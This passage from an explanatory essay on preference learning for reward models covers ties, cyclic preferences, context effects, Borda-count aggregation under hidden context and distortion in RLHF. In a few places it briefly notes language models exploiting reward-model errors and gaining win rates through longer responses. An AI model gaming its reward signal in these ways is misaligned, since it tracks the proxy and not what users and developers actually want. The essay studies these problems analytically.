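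For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst versions made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring version as the winner, made the translations worse. When the tied pairs were added using either of the new formulas, the language model did about as well as one trained only on clear pairs and stayed closer to the starting model. Results for summaries were similar.

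Ordinary DPO on clear pairs also produced a model with near-certain preferences between tied translations. Using the Rao-Kupper rule for telling ties from wins, this model identified only 33% of new tied pairs, compared with 72% after Rao-Kupper training. But Rao-Kupper training lowered accuracy on clear pairs from 87% to 75%.

Liu and colleagues had two AI models label ties in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Tie-aware training beat ordinary DPO more often as the share of tied pairs in the training set rose. But ties were rare in the full data. Of more than 160,000 pairs, one model labeled 847 as ties and the other labeled 3,553. At the tie threshold Liu and colleagues used, 1.61, equally good responses would tie two-thirds of the time, and responses three points apart would tie 19% of the time. They chose that threshold because it gave the best accuracy with a small language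 model, so it is weak evidence of how often people see a tie.

Neither group used ties from human raters. Their ties are pairs that a program or an AI model rated about equal, so the experiments can't show what happens when a person declares a tie because two responses are hard to compare.

### Draws on Arena

Users declared a tie in 20.4% of the nearly 1.4 million Arena votes analyzed in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). Arena's own ranking counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. The original Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, which use one tie parameter for all pairs of chatbots, were off by more than 10% on ties. Letting the parameter vary between pairs cut the error about a hundredfold. The difference between two chatbots' scores alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how often users declare a tie.

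Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, asked whether a draw means that two chatbots are equally good. They used three sets of Arena votes, with about 160,000 comparisons in total. Draws made up 30% to 40% of each set. Rating systems normally move two chatbots' ratings closer together after a draw. When the researchers skipped these updates, the ratings predicted later results better, including later draws. The relative gain was small, between 0.5% and 3.0% depending on the rating system, but skipping the same number of randomly chosen votes brought no gain.

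They also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the users' questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings had almost no effect on how often draws occurred. Draws were less common only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps, by 4% to 11%.

This is good evidence against using draws to equalize the ratings of chatbots, but much weaker evidence against using them in a reward model. A chatbot's rating is an average over many questions, while a reward model scores individual responses. If a strong and a weak chatbot both give the right capital of France, their answers are equally good, and a reward model should give them similar scores.

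### Whether to offer the button

Survey researchers have long debated whether to offer a middle answer or "don't know". In experiments described in Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), offering a middle answer typically raised the share of people who gave it by 10 to 20 percentage points but hardly changed the balance between the two sides among everyone else. Davidson's model would predict this stability when a tie button is added. The Rao-Kupper model predicts a shift, but in the example above A's share of the clear choices rises only from 73% to 77%, which a survey could easily miss.

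The case for leaving these options out is that they let people avoid thinking. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Jon Krosnick and colleagues examined nine experiments and found that "no opinion" answers were more common among people with less education, among people who put in little effort, and late in a survey. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time, so many people who would have chosen it probably had some opinion. Raters paid per judgment have a similar reason to press a tie button instead of reading two long responses.

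Forcing a choice can make people invent an answer. A rater who knows no pharmacology should be able to answer "don't know" when comparing two doses, since that records their lack of knowledge better than a tie does.

A developer can get most of the benefits of both designs by offering a tie and then asking raters who choose it which response they would pick if they had to. Liu and colleagues, who assume that forced choices are random, describe this procedure as a thought experiment. Running it with real raters would also test that assumption. In the example with a gap of 1, raters who first declared a tie would pick the better response 50% of the time if they chose at random, 56% under the Rao-Kupper model and 73% under Davidson's.

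## Intransitive preferences

A rater who can't weigh kindness against thoroughness may also contradict herself across three responses. Suppose she prefers a thorough answer to the sleep question over a brief one, the brief one over a friendly one, and the friendly one over the thorough one. Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C means also preferring A to C. Hers are intransitive because they form a cycle. No reward model can assign scores that match all three choices, because the thorough answer would have to score higher than itself.

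### Where cycles come from

A sensible rule can produce a stable cycle of preferences. Suppose a rater cares most about accuracy but can't judge it finely. She picks the more accurate answer when the two differ by more than one point in accuracy, and otherwise picks the friendlier one. Answer A has 2 points for accuracy and 6 for friendliness, B has 3 and 4, and C has 4 and 2. She picks A over B and B over C for friendliness, but C over A because it is two points more accurate. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, uses the same numbers for job applicants and calls the rule a lexicographic semiorder. In Luce's semiorder, which has a threshold on one quality, only indifference is intransitive, but adding a second quality can make preference intransitive too.

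Noise alone can produce a cycle. A rater who flips a coin for each pair among three items produces one a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model, with one-point gaps from A to B and from B to C, produces a cycle 12.7% of the time. The model always makes the two directions of a cycle equally likely.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if every member is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in 1785. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

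A developer could tell these cases apart by asking each rater to compare all three pairs twice, some days apart. A rater with a stable cycle would repeat it, while a rater choosing at random would repeat a given cycle only one time in eight. If the cycle appears only in the majority vote, each rater would have a consistent order. Most preference datasets can't be used for this check because they contain one judgment per pair.

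### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Since people's choices vary, researchers usually test transitivity on choice frequencies. Let P(AB) be the proportion of the time people choose A over B, and suppose P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least 50%. Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(AC) to be at least 50% too. Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(AC) to be at least as high as the larger of P(AB) and P(BC). The Bradley-Terry model imposes both conditions and also fixes the exact value of P(AC), because it sets the odds of choosing A over C equal to the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C.

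*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits comparisons into a linear part, which scores can reproduce, and a cyclic part. The table applies one of the paper's examples to log-odds. The linear part puts A one point above B and B one point above C. The cyclic part adds the same amount to A over B, B over C and C over A. The last column shows the score gap between neighbors (A and B, or B and C) that a Bradley-Terry model would learn from many judgments split equally among the three pairs.

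| Cyclic part | A over B | B over C | A over C | Transitivity | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 88% | Strong | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 80% | 83% | Strong | 1.06 |
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 73% | Weak only | 1.00 |
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 27% | Neither | 0.34 |

The model learns the same scores from the first and third rows, although the choices in them are quite different. Only the last row contains a majority cycle.

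Strong transitivity can also fail without any cyclic preference. Thurstone's ambiguous specimen, for example, violates it because of unequal noise.

### Marriage partners and gambles

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May reported an experiment in which 62 college students chose between imaginary marriage partners. X was very intelligent, plain and well off. Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The students preferred X to Y by 39 to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5, and Z to X by 33 to 29, so the majority preferences formed a cycle. Seventeen students also showed this cycle in their own choices, and none showed the reverse.

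Bradley-Terry noise can't easily explain a split of 17 to 0, because under that model each student would have been equally likely to produce either cycle, even if scores differed between students. But the split is consistent with weak transitivity. If every student had a 63% chance of choosing X over Y, a 92% chance of choosing Y over Z, and an even chance between X and Z, and made each choice independently, about 18 students would produce the observed cycle and one would produce the reverse. Tversky lists May's experiment among those that found no significant violation of weak transitivity. Each student chose only once per pair, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's cycle was stable.

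Tversky therefore asked the same people many times, using five gambles that ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Each 25-cent reduction in the prize came with a slightly better chance of winning and higher expected winnings. Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in chance and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large.

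He tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. They judged each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. Six of the eight violated weak transitivity, five of them significantly, and every violation was in the expected direction. One student chose the gamble with the larger prize 75% to 85% of the time when comparing neighboring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model would predict 99.7% for that choice, based on the neighboring pairs.

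Tversky selected both the gambles and the students, so the experiment shows that such patterns can occur but not how common they are. When he tested 36 other students, 13 met his selection criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the differences in chance, and eight when he reduced the differences in prize. Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reviews six replications of the gamble task and also finds that many people violate weak transitivity in ways its model predicts.

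### Preferences that change from moment to moment

A violation of weak transitivity doesn't prove that anyone has cyclic preferences. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a professor who always picks the nearer of two meeting places. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. From nearest to farthest, the meeting places are A, B, C from the first building, B, C, A from the second and C, A, B from the third. Over a term she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although her preferences are transitive on each day. Majority votes can form the same cycle when every voter's preferences are transitive, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

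Such a mixture of consistent orders can't produce every set of frequencies. If the professor prefers A to B on 90% of days and B to C on 90% of days, both must hold on at least 80% of days, so she must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general,

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1

If everyone's preferences are transitive at every moment, three options can form a cycle in which each beats the next equally often, but only up to two-thirds of the time. A rate of 70% would require someone's preferences to be cyclic at some moment. Careless errors couldn't explain it, because they pull choice frequencies toward 50%.

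Regenwetter and colleagues applied this inequality to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations at about the 5% rate they would expect by chance. Some violations in Tversky's table look large. One student chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.75 one all 20 times, and the $4.75 gamble over the $4.00 one 11 times. The student should therefore have chosen $5.00 over $4.00 about 11 times or more, but did so only four times. With 20 such inequalities to check for each of eight students, one or two differences of this size could be due to chance.

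The reanalysis seriously weakens the case for stable cycles, but passing the test doesn't prove that preferences are transitive. Someone who followed one cycle half the time and its reverse the other half would choose each option in every pair 50% of the time and pass easily. One of Tversky's students described using the threshold rule, and his choices fitted the description. The dispute matters little for a reward model, because one fixed set of scores can't reproduce a rater's choices whether she has a stable cycle or an order that changes with her mood.

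### What Bradley-Terry does with a perfect cycle

Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. Every response then wins 70% of its comparisons with one of the others and 30% with the other, so each wins half overall. A Bradley-Terry model fits best when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, which happens here only if all three scores are equal. The model therefore gives each response a 50% chance of winning any comparison, as if all three were equally good.

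The scores are equal only if each pair appears equally often in the dataset. If the dataset has no comparisons between C and A, the model scores A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C. It then predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, even though C beats A 70% of the time.

Training on equal scores also leaves unchanged how often the language model writes each response. A starting model that writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each would keep those proportions, even though a model that always wrote C would beat it 64% of the time.

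### Placing responses on a circle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the single score with a position in several dimensions. In the simplest version of their general preference model, each response is a point on a circle of radius 1. If A has coordinates (a₁, a₂) and B has coordinates (b₁, b₂), then

P(A over B) = logistic(λ × (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁))

The expression in brackets is the sine of the angle from A to B, and λ sets how strong preferences can be on that prompt. If A is at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, the angle from each response to the next is 120 degrees, whose sine is 0.866. With λ at 0.98, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Two responses tie if they are at the same point or directly opposite each other on the circle.

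The full model adds up the results from several circles. With enough circles, it can represent any set of pairwise preferences among a finite number of responses. It processes each response only once, so comparing nine responses takes nine passes. A network that reads two responses together could also learn cycles, but it would need at least 36 passes to compare every pair.

Zhang and colleagues trained this model and a Bradley-Terry model on four sets of cyclic preferences. The general preference model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley-Terry got between 50% and 63% right. A single scale can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. The researchers made the cycles by switching criteria between comparisons. In one set, for example, they chose the better response by honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness in turn. Each criterion ranks the responses consistently,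 so an ordinary reward model that received the criterion as an input would not face a cycle. The experiment shows that the new model can learn cyclic preferences, but it doesn't show that people have them.

On RewardBench, the general preference model raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. RewardBench has only two responses per prompt, so it contains no cycles to predict. The gain may come from the network's more flexible final layer.

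### Training toward responses that nothing beats on average

When preferences are cyclic, no single response is best, so a developer needs a different goal for the language model. One option is to look for the response distribution with the best result against its toughest opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Here π and π′ are language models, each of which assigns probabilities to responses. Game theorists call the solution a Nash equilibrium. In the 70% cycle, a model that always writes A loses 70% of the time to one that always writes C. A model that writes each response a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any opponent.

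Training works toward this goal by repeatedly comparing the language model's own responses. In each round, the language model writes several responses to each prompt, the preference model compares them, and the algorithm makes those with above-average results more likely. If the current model writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C wins 64% of its comparisons with the model's own responses, A wins 50% and B wins 36%. Training therefore makes C more common, which later favors B, and B's growth then favors A.

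A fixed opponent would not have this effect. The best reply to the starting model is always to write C, even though B beats C 70% of the time.

Because the probabilities can keep cycling, Zhang and colleagues prove only that the average of the models from all rounds approaches the equilibrium. They ran three rounds and tested the model from each, but the proof doesn't cover individual models.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, training with a general preference model gave a higher win rate than training with Bradley-Terry, but a lower one after a correction for response length. The benchmark uses an AI judge to compare responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After three rounds, the language model trained with the smaller general preference model won 48.3% of comparisons, against 44.2% with Bradley-Terry, but its responses were 20% longer. After the correction, the win rates were 37.7% and 42.2%. With the larger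 preference models, the general preference model was ahead by 3.0 points before the correction and behind by 1.4 points after it.

### Separating cycles from overall quality

A single circle has trouble when one response is better than everything in a cycle. To beat A, B and C, a fourth response would need all three to lie within the half-circle ahead of it, but points 120 degrees apart never fit in half a circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that even with more circles, some cycle always leaves no room for a response that beats all its members. They therefore add an ordinary score:

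log odds of A over B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

A response with a high enough score r wins however complicated the cycle is. On RewardBench 2, this hybrid scored 57.6% with a small language model, compared with 55.9% for Bradley-Terry and 56.4% for the best general preference model. With a larger language model, the hybrid scored 71.0% and the other two each scored 70.1%. These gains are small. Removing one of the hybrid's components sometimes changed the result by as much, and removing a constraint from one version raised its score from 70.7% to 71.3%.

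Huang and colleagues also vary the weights of the two parts while training the language model, multiplying the ordinary score by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t in round t. The cyclic part's weight is therefore 0 in the first round and only 0.42 in the third. With the smaller preference model, this schedule raised the best length-corrected result on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 43.0% to 44.8%. Because the schedule reduces the cyclic part's weight, the improvement is weak evidence that modeling cycles helps.

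Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, treat each of the circles as a different aspect of quality and rescale the results on each before adding them, so that no single aspect dominates. Their language model reached 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the length correction, compared with 41.9% for a similar algorithm with a Bradley-Terry reward model, and its responses were shorter. They attribute the gain to less exploitation of the reward model's errors, which would be useful even if preferences contained no cycles.

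Another approach is to look for several consistent orders behind the choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) assumes that each choice comes from one of up to five Bradley-Terry models, picked at random with fixed probabilities. The paper applies this mixture to seven language models' choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In most cases, the mixture predicted new choices at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. Some of the orders were wrong. One language model put Denver among the three largest American cities in two of its orders and 41st out of 50 in another.

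Chawla and colleagues also analyzed human choices about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. The largest group of choices, 59%, favored saving children and pregnant women. Another 26% favored people of high status, such as doctors and executives, and the remaining 15% followed a third ranking. If people followed these rankings exactly, the 59% would decide every pair, so there would be no majority cycle. Disagreement can therefore make a single scale misleading without producing cycles. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't fully distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

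### How often cycles occur

Papers on language model training often describe cycles as common. For example, *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes intransitive preferences as something developers see frequently. But published cycle rates are often for AI judges rather than people.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers and tests three AI models as judges on a sample of them. The share of judgments that formed cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Random choices would give 25%, and a Bradley-Terry rater with one-point gaps would give 12.7%, so these rates don't prove that the judges' preferences are cyclic. The order of the answers may have caused some of the cycles. Swapping it lowered the accuracy of Llama-4 and Gemini 2.5 by nearly two percentage points but hardly changed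 GPT-4o's.

Counting the tasks with at least one cycle gives much higher figures. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, had GPT-4o compare every pair among ten responses to the same task. Its judgments contained at least one cycle on 64% of programming tasks and 38% of mathematics tasks. But ten responses contain 120 groups of three, and a cycle in any one of them is enough for the task to count. The number of cycles is also a poor measure of inconsistency. If a judge ranks ten responses perfectly except for one reversed pair, that reversal creates eight cycles if the last response beats the first, but only one if the third beats the first.

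Jahan and colleagues don't report how often their human preference data contains cycles, and most of it couldn't contain any. Their largest source is comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred if it scores higher than an earlier one. Preferences derived from a single set of scores can't form a cycle. The InstructGPT data can't contain cycles either, because its pairs come from rankings.

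## How the options on show and the rater's circumstances change a choice

A rater whose preferences never form a cycle may still choose differently when another response is shown. Luce's choice axiom rules this out because it implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other responses are shown.

### Red buses, blue buses and cats

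Economists' standard counterexample is a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds an otherwise identical blue bus. The axiom keeps the odds of car against red bus at one to one, and the commuter doesn't care about color, so the car and each bus get a third of the trips. But a second color of bus gives the commuter no reason to drive less. They would more plausibly keep driving half the time and split the other trips evenly between the buses, which makes the odds of car against red bus two to one.

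Yellott's drinks example avoided this difficulty by offering the same number of identical cups of coffee, tea and milk. If only the tea came in ten identical cups, the model would predict that someone who liked all three drinks equally would choose coffee a twelfth of the time instead of a third.

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) give an example in which "dog", "cat" and "feline" are three guesses at a person's favorite pet. If half of people prefer dogs, "dog" should win half the time whether or not "feline" is on the list, but a model that gives the three words equal scores predicts that "dog" will win a third of the time. Such a model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the axiom that the relative odds of choosing between two options don't depend on what else is on the list. They argue that preferences about text can't satisfy this axiom, because almost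 any message can be reworded without changing its meaning. The problem is especially likely to affect chatbots, since a language model that answers the same question several times often repeats itself in different words.

### How a popular answer gets a low score

Suppose 60% of raters want a long answer to the sleep question and 40% want a short one. A developer shows them two long answers and one short one and asks them to pick the best. Raters who want a long answer split evenly between the two long ones, so each long answer gets 30% of the choices and the short one gets 40%. A reward model that fits these choices scores the short answer 0.29 above either long one. If the developer had shown one answer of each kind, the long one would have scored 0.41 higher. Training on the three-answer sets therefore pushes the language model toward the answer most raters don't want, which is the perverse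 incentive in the paper's subtitle.

Xu and colleagues derive that the majority's favorite kind of answer loses if its share of the responses in mixed sets, those containing both kinds, is larger than the share of raters who prefer it. If the starting model writes long answers 80% of the time and raters see four responses at once, long answers make up 66% of the responses in mixed sets, so they lose even if 60% of raters prefer them. This failure is more likely when the starting model leans toward the popular answer. With pairs, every mixed set contains one answer of each kind, so the majority's favorite wins.

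They tested this on one question, whether the physicist Robert Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 supplied longer ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, who wanted an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. When each choice offered one answer of each kind, the reward model predicted about 70% of test choices correctly. When each choice offered one short answer and three long ones, the reward model tended to score the short answers higher and predicted test choices worse than guessing would. The simulated raters still chose a long answer about 70% of the time, but those choices were split among three answers, so each long answer was chosen about 23% of the time and the short one about 30%. The experiment involved no people, but the same arithmetic would apply to any raters who find the long answers interchangeable.

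Developers can avoid this failure by collecting full rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Splitting full rankings into pairs would still show that 60% of raters put each long answer above the short one. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting choices from larger sets into pairs might also help, but it wouldn't if raters named only their favorite. Pairing the favorite with each rejected answer would give the short answer 40 wins for every 30 losses against each long one, so the short answer would still score 0.29 higher.

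Some training methods fail even when raters compare only two responses. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the variety of people's preferences, uses the log probability of a response as its score. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, which has 10 possible phrasings, and 40% prefer another, which has 100. To match these choices, the language model must make each phrasing of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second. It then expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Since longer responses have more possible phrasings, Xu and colleagues expect this method to favor them.

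### Decoys and compromises

In these examples, similar options take votes from each other. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) found in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* that adding an option can also help the one it resembles. They had 153 business students choose among products, each described by two numbers. One beer cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, and another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a decoy that cost $1.80 and was rated 40, which made it plainly worse than the first beer but still cheaper than the second.

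Across six kinds of product, adding a decoy raised the share of students choosing the option that beat it by an average of 9.2 percentage points, although almost nobody chose the decoy. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only three points, perhaps because many repeated their earlier answers. This attraction effect breaks a weaker rule called regularity, which requires only that a new option never make an existing one more popular. A version of Thurstone's model in which the two buses share their noise can explain the commuter's choices, but it can't explain the beer choices because it obeys regularity.

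The compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, is the tendency to choose an option more often when it falls between two others. In an experiment by Simonson and Amos Tversky, people chose a $170 camera and a $240 one equally often. When they could also choose a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 camera and 22% chose the $170 one.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that the attraction effect depends on presenting options as numbers. They ran 19 studies in which people tasted drinks, looked at photographs or chose among familiar things such as fruit and films, and found no attraction effect in any. In one, 53% of people chose grape Kool-Aid over cherry, and 39% chose it when diluted grape was also offered, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.06).

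Their most direct test used gambles. When the chances of winning appeared as numbers, a decoy raised the share of people choosing a risky gamble from 14% to 28%. When the shaded part of a wheel showed the same chances, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. A second study with 791 people produced nearly the same result.

Others have struggled to reproduce the effect. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts, of which 11 produced a reliable effect. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, found no effect when people chose among movies. Defenders reply that the effect appears only when people notice that the decoy is worse. That could explain some failures, such as a study of hotel rooms in which 13% of people chose the decoy. It doesn't explain the gambles well,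 because few people chose the decoy there, whether they saw numbers or wheels.

*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that attraction, compromise and similarity effects all reliably change how popular one option is relative to another. Researchers mostly disagree about which kinds of options produce these effects. Raters read chatbot responses as prose, which is more like looking at a photograph than reading a table of prices and ratings, so a clearly inferior third response probably does little to change which of the other two they prefer.

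Near-duplicates are a bigger concern, because raters can split their votes among them without any bias. AI models that choose among options may behave similarly. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested one such model, Jev, on sorting bank customers' questions by topic. Adding an option changed Jev's top choice on 5% to 6% of questions, and an option similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer, as the similarity effect predicts.

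### Judging one answer or two

A rater may also judge a response differently when it appears alone. In a 1996 experiment, the behavioral scientist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a secondhand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the smaller dictionary and $27 for the larger one. People who saw only one offered more for the smaller dictionary, an average of $24 compared with $20 for the larger. Hsee argued that a torn cover looks bad on its own, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another dictionary.

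Raters who compare responses are doing what psychologists call joint evaluation, while a chatbot user normally sees one answer, which is closer to separate evaluation. Suppose one answer to the user whose father died lists six steps warmly, and another lists twelve steps in a flat tone. A rater who sees both will notice what the first one leaves out. A user who sees only the first may be happy with it and then miss a deadline because of a step it omitted.

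The better method therefore depends on what the developer wants to know. Separate evaluation is a better guide to whether users will like an answer, but joint evaluation can be better for judging whether it will serve them well, just as the larger dictionary is more useful to someone looking up a rare word. However, a side-by-side comparison can also exaggerate differences that no user would notice, such as slightly smoother wording.

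### What a reward model does with hidden context

Raters who see the same two responses still differ in ways the data doesn't record. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) write the value of a response a as u(a, z), where z is hidden context such as the rater's income, the day of the week, the instructions or a momentary slip.

In one example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most of these customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The change is slightly better for most users but much worse for those who need the money.

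Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response is its average choice frequency against the other responses:

Borda(a) = average over b of P(a over b)

The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each response any score. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

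| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Response A beats both B and C, but B has the highest Borda count and gets the highest score. The reward model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but A actually beats B 60% of the time. If the developer had left C out of the dataset, A would have scored higher than B. A third response can therefore reverse the order of the other two even if it doesn't change any rater's choice between them.

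*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favoring broad acceptability over depth of support. In this example, B wins because nobody puts it last. The 60% of raters could exploit this by pretending to prefer C to B, which would lower B's count to 40% and put A first.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

With only two responses, the Borda count is just a majority vote. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 5 units. If everyone always chooses the response they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and scores 0.41 higher than B. But the average value of A minus the average value of B is

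0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

so B is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it has. The orders do agree if hidden context adds independent noise with the same ordinary distribution, such as a normal curve, to every response.

They also show that the Borda count replaces each rater's value for a response with its percentile among all the responses. A large difference in value therefore counts for more than a small one only if it spans more responses. This hurt the low-income students, but the researchers note that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

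Distributional preference learning, a proposed remedy, gives each response a range of possible values. One version learns a mean and a standard deviation for each response and predicts choices with Thurstone's law, letting the noise differ between responses but assuming it is uncorrelated. Another learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced values a response might have.

The researchers tested both on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, without giving the model labels to distinguish the two kinds of judgment. In the first version, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in value on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined, which showed that the model was missing information.

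They then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range, so that responses with disputed values scored low. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. Cautious scoring reduced this to 20% with the first version and 13% with the second, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Without cautious scoring, both versions did so over 30% of the time, so the benefit came from avoiding disputed responses. Cautious scoring might also make a chatbot avoid other subjects that divide its users, including Pell Grants. The method also can't recover the average values, because it learns from the same comparisons.

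### How much average value pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average value a developer can lose by relying on pooled comparisons. They assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with a score gap equal to s times the difference in value. The number s is the same for everyone, and a larger s means that choices follow values more closely. Dividing the values in the earlier example by 5 fits them to this scale, so that 60% of users prefer A by 0.2 and 40% prefer B by 1. If s is 5, the majority choose A only 73% of the time and the minority nearly always choose B, so B wins 56% of comparisons. If s is 10, the majority choose A 88% of the time, and A wins 53% of comparisons despite its lower average value.

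The distortion of a method is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

which is about 5 when s is 10. To see why, suppose 9% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 91% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.02. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so every comparison comes out even. The special response is worth five times as much on average as any other, but the comparisons give no clue which one it is.

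RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Its distortion grows at least in proportion to s and at most with the square of s when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it can grow exponentially when there is one. Exponential growth can happen when most comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never writes. The other responses' scores then mainly reflect how they do against that one, but the language model has to choose among the others. Training toward a Nash equilibrium, as some methods for cyclic preferences do, achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the penalty.

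Gölz and colleagues built these examples as worst cases, so they don't show how much RLHF loses in practice. They also leave open how large the distortion can get when the responses in the dataset come from the starting model itself. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that pooling anonymous raters reduces welfare when the training data systematically misrepresents people's preferences and those preferences matter a great deal once the model is in use. The Pell Grant example meets both conditions.

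### Comparing strength between people

Like the averages for the lottery and the sure payment, all of these need a common unit of value, which choices can't establish. If one user had values twice as large as another's but half the s, the two would make the same choices equally often. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by giving everyone the same s and the same range of values, from 0 to 1. Economists have objected to comparing value between people since the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's.

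Here too, the choice of unit can change which option has the higher average. If the 40% who prefer B by 5 units use bigger numbers than everyone else, their preferences may be no stronger than the majority's. Counting each person's preference as one unit would make A better by 0.2 on average, instead of worse by 1.4.

A developer who won't compare how strongly raters feel still has to combine their choices, and a majority vote gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one. Sometimes evidence outside the ratings shows how much a choice matters to different people. For example, a student who never hears about the Pell Grant can lose thousands of dollars a year, while one who doesn't need it loses a few seconds reading about it.

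## Anchoring, question order and judgments formed on the spot

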